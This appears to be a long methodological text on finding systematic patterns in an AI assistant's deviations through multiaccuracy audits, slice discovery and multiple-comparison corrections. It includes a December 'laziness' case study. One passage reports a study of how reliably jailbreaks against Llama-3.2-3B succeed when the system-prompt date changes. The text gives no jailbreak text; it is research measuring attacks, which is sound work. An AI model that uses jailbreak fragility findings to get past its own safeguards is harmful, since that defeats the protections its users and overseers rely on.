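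The theorem assumes an overall rate of ½, but the assistant's rate is 5%. At that rate, the rule from feature A is right for 87.8% of prompts, while never predicting a deviation is right for 95%. The developers can correct for this by weighting each prompt by the size of its residual. The 500 deviations then count 0.95 each and the other 9,500 prompts count 0.05 each, so both groups have a total weight of 475. With these weights, guessing scores 50%, feature A scores 59.5% and feature B scores 51.9%. Kearns and colleagues' algorithms similarly penalize mistakes on some examples more than others.

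*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) defines the audit in terms of residuals, y − p(x). It calls a predictor multiaccurate if the average of c(x)·(y − p(x)) is close to zero for every c in the class, where c(x) can be 1 inside a slice and 0 outside it. A weak agnostic learner is enough to build such a predictor. But the paper also proves that a multiaccurate predictor can be useless for predicting outcomes, even when some rule in the class has a correlation of ½ with them. So if the developers revise p(x) until no slice on their list has a large average residual, the predictor may still be bad at predicting which prompts will cause deviations.

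Learning theorists already had strong evidence that weak agnostic learning is hard, so the equivalence is strong evidence that auditing is hard too. Kearns and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, there are some data for which no algorithm can audit all combinations of yes/no features in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. In the example of the French and English prompts, neither language feature showed anything by itself, so a search that builds up slices one feature at a time would have had nothing to guide it. If a tendency depended on ten of the 30 features in the same way, no combination of nine or fewer would reveal it, and there are about 30 million sets of ten to try.

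Auditing may be hard even when the features follow a normal distribution. Hsu and colleagues study this case, with each group consisting of everyone whose weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. When the threshold is zero, so each group contains half the population, they can audit efficiently to any chosen precision. But they show that if the threshold can take any value, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, assuming a certain cryptographic problem is hard. This holds even if the algorithm only has to determine whether a harmed group exists.

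But these results apply to the worst case, and ordinary data are often much easier. Logistic regression and neural networks routinely learn rules that are intractable to learn in the worst case. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each data distribution separately, so a method that predicts the deviations on the developers' prompts can also find slices of those prompts.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues tested this on four real datasets of 396 to 2,053 records, using linear regression to search for groups. They often found unequal error rates between subgroups, even for classifiers trained with other researchers' methods to have equal rates for each single attribute. This is good evidence that the search works in practice, but weaker evidence that the disparities would recur in new data, because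 the team treated each dataset as the whole population and did not test the groups on other records.

A heuristic is also more informative when it finds a slice, because the developers can then count the deviations in it and test it on new prompts. If it finds nothing, their list may still contain a bad slice. Hsu and colleagues point out that linear regression is not guaranteed to find one.

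## Methods that search for the feature

So far, the developers of the fictional assistant have picked features and tested them. They could instead first test whether anything about a prompt predicts its residual, and only then look for which feature does. The first step takes a single test, no matter how many features there are.

### One test for any structure

The developers split the 10,000 prompts at random into two halves. On the first half, they train a model to predict the residual from the prompt, using as many features as they like. They then use the model to score the other 5,000 prompts and check whether prompts with higher scores have larger residuals. If the deviations are slips, the model can predict residuals in the second half only by luck, and an ordinary p-value accounts for that luck. The developers test only the finished model on the second half, so they don't need to correct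 for the thousands of features that training may have searched through.

Suppose the model learns to give long prompts a higher score. If the halves are alike, the second half has 70 deviations among 500 long prompts and 180 among 4,500 others, which gives a z of about 9.7. If the model had instead learned a combination of 20 slices that had high deviation rates in the first half only by chance, their combined rate should fall back to about 5% in the second half.

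*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) turned this idea into an audit. A learning algorithm, the auditor, receives some examples and returns a function h(x) fitted to the residuals. The audit checks the multiaccuracy condition only for h(x), rather than for every function in a class. The predictor passes if the average of h(x)·(y − p(x)) is at most some small tolerance.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a network trained to tell men from women in photographs. On one set of photographs, the network misclassified 21.6% of the women and 0.4% of the men. The auditor had no labels for skin color. In the first round, its highest-scoring photographs were all of women. After one correction to the network, they were all of dark-skinned women, the group with the highest original error rate (39.8%). The team displayed only a few photographs per round, but these suggest that an auditor's scores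 can help people see where the errors are.

Passing an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one, because an auditor can miss real effects. For example, a linear regression on the two language features would miss the mismatch between French and English. If the input encoding dropped punctuation, no auditor could find an effect of question marks. Testing on only half of the data also reduces power. Even if the auditor picked out exactly feature B, the question mark, its z would fall from 2.75 to about 1.9, just short of significance.

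An audit of average residuals can also miss errors when the attribution gives different prompts different rates. Suppose p(x) is 2% for half of the French requests and 8% for the other half, but the true rates are reversed. The residuals for French requests still average zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a stricter condition, multicalibration, which applies to each predicted value separately. Among French requests with a predicted rate of 2%, about 2% must deviate, so the reversed rates would fail. For the developers' uniform rate of 5%, the two conditions are the same.

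If the test finds structure, the developers still have to work out where it is. A small decision tree may show this directly, but a large neural network may predict the residuals well without anyone understanding how.

### Enumerating combinations

The most direct search goes through combinations of listed features. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early program for this called Slice Finder. It takes a table of each example's features and the model's error on that example. It first tests every slice defined by one condition, such as "education = doctorate", then slices defined by two, and so on. It reports a slice if the errors inside are significantly larger than those outside and the difference is large enough to matter in practice. The output is a short list with simpler and larger slices first. Slice Finder limits false discoveries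 during the search with a method called alpha-investing.

Chung and colleagues measure the size of a difference by

effect size = √2 × (average error inside − average error outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

For the assistant, this gives about 0.35 for feature A and 0.09 for feature B. Slice Finder's comparisons on real data used a threshold of 0.4, and at that setting it would not report even feature A. Like the share of variance, this measure makes a substantial difference look small when outcomes are yes/no.

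Once Slice Finder has reported a slice, it does not search inside it. If it reported long prompts, it would never check whether long prompts containing code were much worse. Sagadeeva and Boehm objected that this rule may hide the most interesting slices. Their program, SliceLine, instead gives every slice a score:

score = α × (slice's error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (total examples / examples in slice − 1).

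The first part of the score rewards a high error rate, and the second penalizes a small slice. With SliceLine's usual α of 0.95, feature A scores 0.95 × 1.8 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.26. Feature B scores −0.11, so SliceLine would not report it, because it only reports slices with positive scores.

SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, even though it can skip most of the search. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove prompts, so it never increases the number of deviations. In the developers' data, with a minimum of 100 prompts per slice, a slice needs at least 32 deviations to have a positive score. SliceLine can therefore discard any slice with fewer, along with every slice inside it. Even so, a full search is not always practical. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions per slice on three datasets, two of which had strongly correlated features.

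SliceLine could find the mismatch between French and English. French requests score slightly below zero by themselves, but French requests with an English document and English requests with a French document each score 0.61. The developers would get these as two slices and would have to notice that both describe one tendency.

Enumeration can only find features that are in the table, so more recent work has mostly tried to build tables with better features. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to image models, with features such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. *HiBug2* (2025) also enumerates combinations and drops those with too few examples, but uses machine-generated attributes.

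### Clustering similar inputs

Clustering methods start from an embedding rather than a table. An embedding represents each input as a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have similar lists. Chung and colleagues tried plain clustering as a baseline and got large clusters with effect sizes around zero, because similar inputs don't necessarily cause the same errors.

Domino, the 2022 method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, therefore takes the model's errors into account. It groups examples with similar embeddings, correct labels and predictions. Because its embedding covers both images and text, it can describe each cluster with the phrase closest to it. The team tested Domino in 1,235 settings where the researchers already knew of a slice with poor performance. Domino found that slice in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

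*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by searching directly for examples that have high errors and are close neighbors in the embedding. On Domino's benchmark, 47% to 61% of the method's ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the known slice, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. These figures don't measure how often either method reports a slice that doesn't exist. Yu and colleagues' method always returns a slice of the requested size, so it would return one even if every deviation were a slip.

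Clustering can miss any feature that the embedding barely reflects. For example, a prompt may mean almost the same with and without a question mark, and both versions would then end up in the same cluster. A cluster may also mix several properties. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies the classification of toxic comments, a person says whether examples belong to the slice, and the algorithm uses the answers to refine it.

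### Searching through a model's concepts

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) criticize methods like Domino for taking their descriptions from a second model. Such a description may fit the images in a cluster but have nothing to do with why the first model failed on them. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the label from those concepts alone.

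CB-SLICE takes such a model and a set of examples that it got wrong, with the correct concepts marked. It first changes each predicted concept and measures how much the final prediction moves, to find the concepts most likely to be behind the errors. It then clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. Finally, it changes the concepts again to see which ones determine the cluster an example belongs to. It outputs the clusters, each with the concepts that characterize it.

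CB-SLICE changes the concepts inside the model, so it gives better evidence about causes than a description added afterward. But it cannot find a cause outside the model's list of concepts, and it does not work on an ordinary language model, which has no concept layer. It also clusters only the errors. If "asymmetry" characterizes a cluster, the model may still do well on most asymmetric images, so somebody has to count the successes too.

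Sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret, may offer something similar for text. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses them to turn documents into long lists of concepts and tests many of them at once. An advantage for the developers is that the autoencoder would have learned its features from other text, so nobody could have tailored them to the assistant's deviations.

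### Hypotheses from language models

A language model can also read some of the prompts and suggest in words what the deviations have in common. To test a suggestion such as "the user sounds impatient", the developers need to know which of the 10,000 prompts it applies to. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* that language models can do this labeling for any criterion a person writes down. *GH-ESD* also gets its hypotheses from a language model. It uses a second model to find the image regions they apply to and then runs a statistical check.

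This search takes the raw text and the outcomes as input and produces a sentence that anyone can read. It can find features that no table contains, but it will miss any feature that the model doesn't propose or can't detect in the text.

Labeling errors can also hide a real effect. Suppose that 1,000 prompts sound impatient and have a deviation rate of 14%, while the other 9,000 have a rate of 4%. If the model mislabels one in ten prompts in each group, it will label 1,800 prompts as impatient, half of them wrongly. The deviation rate among those 1,800 will be only 9%.

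The problem would be worse if the labeling model were shown which prompts had caused deviations, since it might then find impatience mainly in those, so the developers should hide the outcomes from it. The model that proposes hypotheses usually needs some outcomes to work from, so its proposals need testing on other prompts. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reviews many of these search methods and accepts them all as sources of candidates, provided that proposal and validation are kept separate.

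### Scientific regret minimization

Starting with the largest residuals doesn't help a developer find patterns in the assistant's deviations, because all 500 have the same residual, 0.95. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) presents a way around this problem for human decisions. The method is to train a flexible model to predict the decisions, then compare the theory with that model's predictions instead of with the decisions themselves. "Regret" refers to the errors that the theory could have avoided.

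Let g(x) be the theory's prediction, f(x) the true rate for an input, and y the observed outcome, which is f(x) plus noise with variance σ². Then

average of (y − g(x))² = average of (f(x) − g(x))² + σ².

Only the first term on the right reflects a fault in the theory. Agrawal and colleagues replace y with the flexible model's estimate of f(x) and call the resulting differences smoothed residuals. If the developers' model predicts a 14% rate for one prompt and 4% for another, the smoothed residuals are 0.09 and −0.01, regardless of what the assistant did. The replacement helps if the model's errors are small compared with the noise. Nobody can observe f(x) directly, so Agrawal and colleagues trusted the model once it predicted people's decisions better than the theory did.

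One study used about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. Its theory assigned a value to each kind of person or animal, with penalties if saving them required the car to swerve or if they were crossing illegally. The theory predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly, while a neural network predicted 76.8%. The small gap meant that the theory was missing some predictable pattern in the decisions.

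The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants supposedly chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% chose to kill the people. The network predicted 17% for that dilemma, so its smoothed residual was small. The largest smoothed residuals came from dilemmas between a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. The theory's penalties outweighed the person's extra value, so it wrongly predicted that most participants would save the animal. The team added a rule that people come before animals, and after four rounds of such changes the theory matched the network's 76.8%.

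Because the team had found these patterns by searching the data, it tested three of the later ones in new, pre-registered experiments. One pattern was that people treat criminals as an exception to the rule about animals. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals less often than other people in all 18 comparisons. In the other two experiments, seven of the eight predicted differences were significant. This is strong evidence that the method can find real tendencies.

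Smoothing can also remove real deviations. Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% as noise, but chance alone would move the average of 649 answers by only a percentage point or two. A fault in the data seems more likely. In an AI system, however, a deviation that affects a single input may be real, as when the language model had memorized the wrong answer to one problem. A flexible predictor would probably smooth over such a case, so the developers should also rerun the prompts that caused deviations and examine any that cause them repeatedly.

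The flexible predictor also helps the developers estimate how much remains to be found. Length (Feature A) accounts for 1.9% of the variance in the residuals. If the predictor accounts for 2% on prompts it was not trained on, length explains nearly all of that. If it accounts for 10%, they should keep searching. Either figure is a minimum, because a better predictor might account for more.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) have since automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, again for human decisions. They used Centaur, a model trained on many psychology experiments, instead of training a new predictor. People chose between two products based on four experts' ratings. A program picked out the choices that Centaur predicted better than the current theory did, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the theory's code to account for them.

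After five rounds, the theories averaged 80.7 on AIC, a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The best theory scored 71.7, but it was the best of 30 runs, and AIC penalizes a theory for its adjustable parameters but not for the number of theories tried, which makes its small lead over Centaur less impressive. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues, the team did not follow up with new experiments.

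### When a convincing slice is wrong

Many of these methods leave it to a person to say what a group of errors has in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. Its 15 participants, all computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, looked at groups of images given to a model that detects objects such as trains and broccoli. Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, had produced 40 of the groups. Another 20 were random samples of the model's errors.

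Each participant saw up to 20 images from each of 12 groups, with the model's mistakes marked. For each group, they wrote a description of where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the images that matched it. The researchers then collected images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

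| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino seems to help, but participants who saw random errors were still right about a third of the time, so not all of the 73% is due to Domino.

Groups that looked coherent were no more reliable than others. When at least 15 of the 20 images from Domino or PlaneSpot matched the participant's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from these two methods. Some of the incorrect hypotheses may have described a real but smaller weakness, since a gap of 15 points counted as incorrect.

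Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms cause much of the problem because they are built to return errors. They may pick out the few pictures of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. A developer could be misled in the same way after reading 20 of the assistant's deviations and noticing that 15 mention a date. If three-quarters of all prompts mention a date, 15 out of 20 is what one would expect from slips.

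Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three people looked at each group. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and each gave a different description for 30% of them. One group can therefore produce several hypotheses, and each is another chance to find a difference that is not real.

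## Why the largest difference found is often false

Suppose all 500 deviations are slips, so nothing about a prompt affects what the fictional assistant does. If the developers test one feature and count any p-value below 0.05 as a discovery, they have a 5% chance of a false discovery. If they test many features and report the one with the lowest p-value, a false discovery becomes likely.

### How the risk grows

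Let α be the threshold, here 0.05. Each test avoids a false discovery with probability 1 − α. If the developers run m independent tests, all of them avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, so the probability of at least one false discovery is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

The chance of at least one false positive is 51% with 14 tests and 79% with the 30 single features. With all 34,280 slices that combine up to three features, it falls short of 100% by a decimal with more than 700 zeros after the point.

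The average number of false discoveries is m × α. For 34,280 slices and α = 0.05, that is 1,714, and about 200 of them would have a p-value of 0.006 or less, as feature B (the question mark) did. If the developers found feature B in such a search, its p-value would give them almost no reason to think its effect is real. Feature A, the length of the prompt, still stands out because its p-value is below 10^−40.

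The formula assumes independent tests, but real slices overlap. For example, the slice of long prompts includes every long prompt that contains code. The average number of false discoveries is still 1,714, because averages add up whether or not the tests are independent. But the false discoveries tend to cluster, so one dataset may produce far fewer than 1,714 and another far more. If 40 significant slices all involve prompts with a date, they may all reflect the same accident.

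False discoveries remain even when there is a real tendency to find. Suppose that length matters and is unrelated to the other 29 features, none of which matter. Of the slices, 30,914 have no condition on length, and about 1,500 of those would still pass the test.

### Why the winner looks too strong

Even when a search finds a real difference, the observed difference is usually larger than the true one. An observed difference is the true difference plus chance error, and picking the largest favors features whose error increased the difference.

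Suppose a feature covers 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts and really raises the deviation rate by one percentage point. The standard error for that slice is 0.73 points, so the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 × 0.73 = 1.4 points to be significant. Any sample that detects the effect must therefore overstate it. About 28% of samples detect it, and in those the observed difference averages 1.9 points, nearly twice the real effect. Feature B's difference was 2.0 points, so even if question marks do matter, their real effect could easily be half that.

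The problem is worse for small slices. The standard error for a slice of 50 prompts is 3.1 points, so small slices tend to rank at the top of a list sorted by deviation rate. The roughly 15 three-feature slices that had at least eight deviations in about 50 prompts by chance would all rank above feature A.

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a model. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, report that keeping the best of 10,000 seeds in image classification produced a spurious 1.82% gain in accuracy. Psychology has had the same problem on a larger scale. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a 2015 project that repeated earlier studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were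 about half as large. Selection is probably a major reason, although some of the repeats may also have differed from the originals in ways that mattered.

Selection can exaggerate a result even when the system involves no randomness. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, studied the date that many language models receive in their system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. They took 786 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) that had all succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, under one particular date. They ran the model deterministically, so with the same date all 786 succeeded again. With eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, only 68% to 85% did. Repeating only the original runs would have made these jailbreaks look perfectly reliable.

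For comparison, the team also tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, without selecting them by outcome. No date in that period significantly changed how often any of six models refused them. This fits the idea that selection caused the drop for the jailbreaks, but jailbreaks may also be more fragile than ordinary prompts.

### Attempts that leave no trace

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot explained this problem in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843), using the share of boys among newborns, which is slightly above half. A statistician might check whether the share differs between births in and out of wedlock, or between towns and the countryside. They could also divide births by season, by whether it is a first or second marriage, by the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion, and so on without limit. The more divisions they try,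 the more likely one will show a marked difference purely by chance.

Cournot considers a difference so large that the usual calculation gives a probability of 0.999 that it is real. Someone who chose the division beforehand might be wrong only once in a thousand such cases, but someone who found it after many attempts could be wrong 999 times in a thousand while making the same claim about the same numbers. If there are no real differences and chance produces such a result once in 1,000 divisions, the formula above gives a 99.9% chance of at least one such result in about 6,900 independent divisions.

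The statistician at least knows how many divisions came before the successful one, but readers usually don't, because unsuccessful attempts "usually leave no traces" and the public hears only about the results that seemed worth reporting. Cournot concludes that such a reader cannot assign any definite chance of error to the result. AI research has the same problem today. Vaccaro points out that an author may present results from GPT-4 without mentioning that they also tried Claude and Gemini.

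Readers still have some basis for judging whether a difference is due to chance. Cournot gives the example of dividing the year's births at the solstices. Most children born between the summer and winter solstices were conceived in the colder half of the year, when people eat, work and live differently, so the share of boys could plausibly differ between the two groups. If the data then show a sizable difference, chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance can produce large differences in a few divisions out of very many, but it would be a coincidence if one of those few were a division that people already had reason to examine.

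The second way is to separate births on even days of the month from births on odd days. Nothing in nature or social life follows that pattern, so Cournot would attribute even a large difference to chance and to how long someone had searched for it. He would change his mind if the difference reappeared in new data, however bizarre it seemed.

In Cournot's view, a verdict on an observed difference has two elements. One is the probability that chance would produce a smaller difference in a division picked at random, which anyone can calculate. The other is a prior judgment about whether the division was a natural one to study, regardless of the difference it turned out to show. He did not think the second could be measured, and he expected people to disagree about it. Most would accept that the department of Seine, which included Paris, is a special case worth looking at, but they might not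 agree about Corsica.

For the assistant, prompt length is a natural feature to examine, like the solstices, while whether a prompt has an even number of characters is an arbitrary one, like the even days. But intuition is a less reliable guide to language models than to births. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million possible dates for ones that would disrupt a model. When the system prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a multiple-choice test fell by 36.5 percentage points, mostly because the model refused to answer. With 14 July of the same year, its score rose by one point. The team measured these changes on questions it had not used in the search, and the drop is far too large to be chance, though hardly anyone would have thought to examine 17 January. The developers should therefore be suspicious of an arbitrary feature found by a long search, but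 they cannot rule it out just because it is arbitrary.

Cournot's judgment is a safeguard only if it does not depend on the result. This is hard to ensure, because most people can think of a reason for almost any difference once they have seen it. If prompts with question marks had deviated less than others instead of more, a developer could have explained the difference by saying that questions are clearer than commands.

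### When a single analysis is enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that running only one test does not avoid the multiple-comparisons problem if the developers chose that test after seeing the data. Suppose a developer skims the deviations, notices that many of the prompts mention a price, and tests only that feature. If the deviations had mostly been in French, the same developer would have tested the language instead. Suppose also that ten independent features could have attracted attention in this way, and that the developer always tests the one that stands out most. The single test then gives a p-value below 0.05 whenever any of the ten would have. The risk of a false discovery is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, the same as if the developer had run all ten tests.

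Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. In a planned analysis, φ is fixed before anyone sees the data. Someone who goes fishing calculates T for many values of φ and reports the best result. With forking paths, the researcher calculates T only once, but φ depends on the data, so the test is really T(y; φ(y)). Researchers who are told they have a multiple-comparisons problem often take it as an accusation of fishing, and reply truthfully that they did only one analysis. Gelman and Loken answer that the p-value is correct only if the researchers would have done the same analysis on different data.

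Gelman and Loken discuss a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported that students could foresee where a picture would appear on a screen. The effect was statistically significant for erotic pictures but not for others. Bem replied to critics that earlier experiments had led him to expect this, and that he had not explored the data to find it. Gelman and Loken do not doubt his account, but they point out that other results would also have fitted his theory. If the students had done significantly worse on the erotic pictures, for example, he could have explained that arousal interfered with their foresight.

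The forking-paths criticism relies on a guess about what researchers would have done with different data, which nobody can check. Gelman and Loken admit that this may seem unfair, but note that a p-value is also a statement about data that did not occur. Their argument shows that the p-value is unreliable, but not that the finding is false. They add that the problem is minor when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. Forking paths could not plausibly account for feature A's z of 13.8.

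AI experiments offer at least as many paths as psychology. Vaccaro lists several dozen choices, including these five:

| Choice | What the developers could vary |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The instructions that the assistant receives before the user's request |
| Sampling settings | How random its answers are, and how many it gives to each prompt |
| Grader | Whether a person or a language model judges the answers, and which model |
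| Definition of a deviation | Whether a partly completed request counts |
| Exclusions | Whether to drop, retry or count refusals and garbled answers |

Five choices with three options each give 3^5 = 243 reasonable versions of the study. The risk of a false discovery is lower than for 243 independent tests, because many versions would analyze the same answers in slightly different ways. But Vaccaro notes that running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas psychologists have to recruit and pay more participants.

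To see how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions, and two rules for outliers. Vaccaro scored each version on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have picked a few versions and reported that language models anchor like people, don't anchor, or do the opposite.

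This is good evidence that readers can learn little about language models in general from a single version of the experiment. It is weaker evidence about false discoveries, because the nine models may really differ in how much they anchor, and the five questions may differ in how much anchoring they produce. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on whether the models anchor.

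A theory can also be flexible enough to fit almost any result. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. They report that daily and weekly rhythms account for about 20% of the variance in its average score. They had expected the scores to fluctuate with periods of about 24 hours and seven days, plus others produced by the interaction of the two. They found six significant periods, ranging from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, but none at 24 hours, and interpret the six as consistent with a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

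However, their formula for the interaction allows a fluctuation at any multiple of one-seventh of a cycle per day, and nearly every frequency is close to one of those multiples. The spacing of the reported frequencies also suggests that the analysis covered almost 90 frequencies. If the 95% significance threshold applied to each one separately, chance alone would produce four or five significant results. In that case, finding six is not very surprising, and the evidence for the rhythms is weaker than it looks.

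### Did GPT-4 write less in December?

Some doubtful findings have causes other than trying too many things. In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving short answers or telling them to do part of the work themselves. OpenAI said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December.

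Rob Lynch, a software developer, tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. He gave it the same programming task many times, with a system prompt that said it was either May or December. According to the figures Willison quotes, the 477 answers for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086. A t-test, the standard way to compare two averages, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10^−7.

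The p-value, 2.28 × 10^−7, is too small for a hidden search to be a believable explanation. Even if Lynch had made 219,000 comparisons, the chance of getting such a result by luck would have been only about 5% (219,000 × 2.28 × 10^−7 ≈ 0.05). Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". The difference is only 5%, but with 477 answers per month the t-test can distinguish it from random variation between answers.

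The AI researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result and could not. In a post quoted by Science Times (2023), he gave a sample size of 240 and wrote that a t-test is invalid because the lengths of the answers do not follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports that Arawjo then used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference.

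The objection to the t-test is weak, because the test only requires the *averages* to vary in a roughly normal way. Averages of 477 answers usually do, even if the individual lengths don't. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so few could have been extreme enough to distort the test. A different test might have given a larger p-value, especially if a few very short answers had pulled down the December average. But if there were no real difference, a p-value of 2 × 10^−7 would be very unlikely even with non-normal lengths.

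Arawjo's failure to reproduce the difference is more important. If the true difference was 212 characters, an experiment with 240 answers per month would have had a 96% chance of detecting it. If 240 was the total for both months, the chance would have been 74%. The Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes an attempt with only 80 answers per month, which gave a p-value of about 0.089. This is weak evidence either way, since an experiment of that size would miss a difference that large almost half the time.

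One possible explanation is that something other than the month differed between Lynch's two sets of answers. If Lynch collected all the May answers first, any change in OpenAI's service in the meantime would have looked like an effect of December. Such changes are common. Leech and colleagues cite a dataset of 63 commercial AI services in which the performance of more than 60% changed substantially over time. Alternating between the two months would have prevented this.

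A more basic weakness is that Lynch used one task and two months. The t-test shows that two particular prompts led to answers of different average length, which is not very surprising, because even trivial prompt changes can affect a model's answers. When Zahran and colleagues switched between dates from 2024 to 2026, the length of an answer changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. These figures are for single answers, so they may overstate how much the average over hundreds of answers would change, but they suggest that a 5% change after a new date is ordinary. December did not stand out in their results, and for Llama-3.2-3B, January dates changed the output unusually strongly. With only two months to compare, Lynch could not have known whether December made the answers shorter or May made them longer.

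Suppose that switching from May to December typically changes the average length by about 200 characters, making answers longer on some tasks and shorter on others, with no overall tendency. A researcher who picks one task at random would then see a difference of at least 212 characters about 30% of the time. The t-test gives a far smaller probability because it accounts only for the variation between answers to the same prompt, which produces a standard error of about 41 characters. Including the variation between tasks raises the standard error to about 204.

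Collecting more answers to the same task would not help, because the standard error could never fall below 200 characters. If Lynch had instead used 20 different tasks, with 24 answers to each per month, the standard error would have been about 61 characters with almost the same number of answers.

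## Corrections for a fixed list of features

Developers who write down their list of features before looking at the deviations know how many tests they will run, so they can make each test stricter to compensate. Some statisticians prefer not to correct, but anyone who does correct must first decide which kind of error to limit.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery in a set of tests. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of false discoveries among the reported ones. If V is the number of false discoveries and R is the number of reported differences, then

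family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)

FDR = E(V / R),

where V/R counts as zero if the developers report nothing.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), by Benjamini and Hochberg, introduced the FDR. It shows that the FDR equals the family-wise error rate when no feature matters, because every reported difference is then false and V/R can only be 0 or 1. When some features do matter, the FDR is usually lower. For example, a list of 40 slices with two false ones counts as a family-wise error, but only 5% of the list is wrong. The FDR is an average over hypothetical repeats of the audit, so the false share of any single list can be much higher.

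Benjamini and Hochberg recommend family-wise control when one mistake could spoil the conclusion, as in a trial that picks a single new treatment from several that seem to beat the standard one. They recommend controlling the FDR for screening, such as when chemists look for drug candidates that they will test again. The developers of the fictional assistant would therefore want family-wise control if they planned to rewrite the goal attribution because of one slice. If they only wanted a list of candidates to test on new prompts, controlling the FDR would be enough.

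### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to keep the family-wise error rate at or below α. With m tests, the developers report only findings with p-values of at most α/m. By the union bound, the chance of any false discovery is then at most α, however the tests are related.

Suppose the developers test ten features at the 5% level. The table gives their p-values in order, with the threshold for each under three methods:

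| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
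| 10 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, they would report the first six features. With Bonferroni, they report two.

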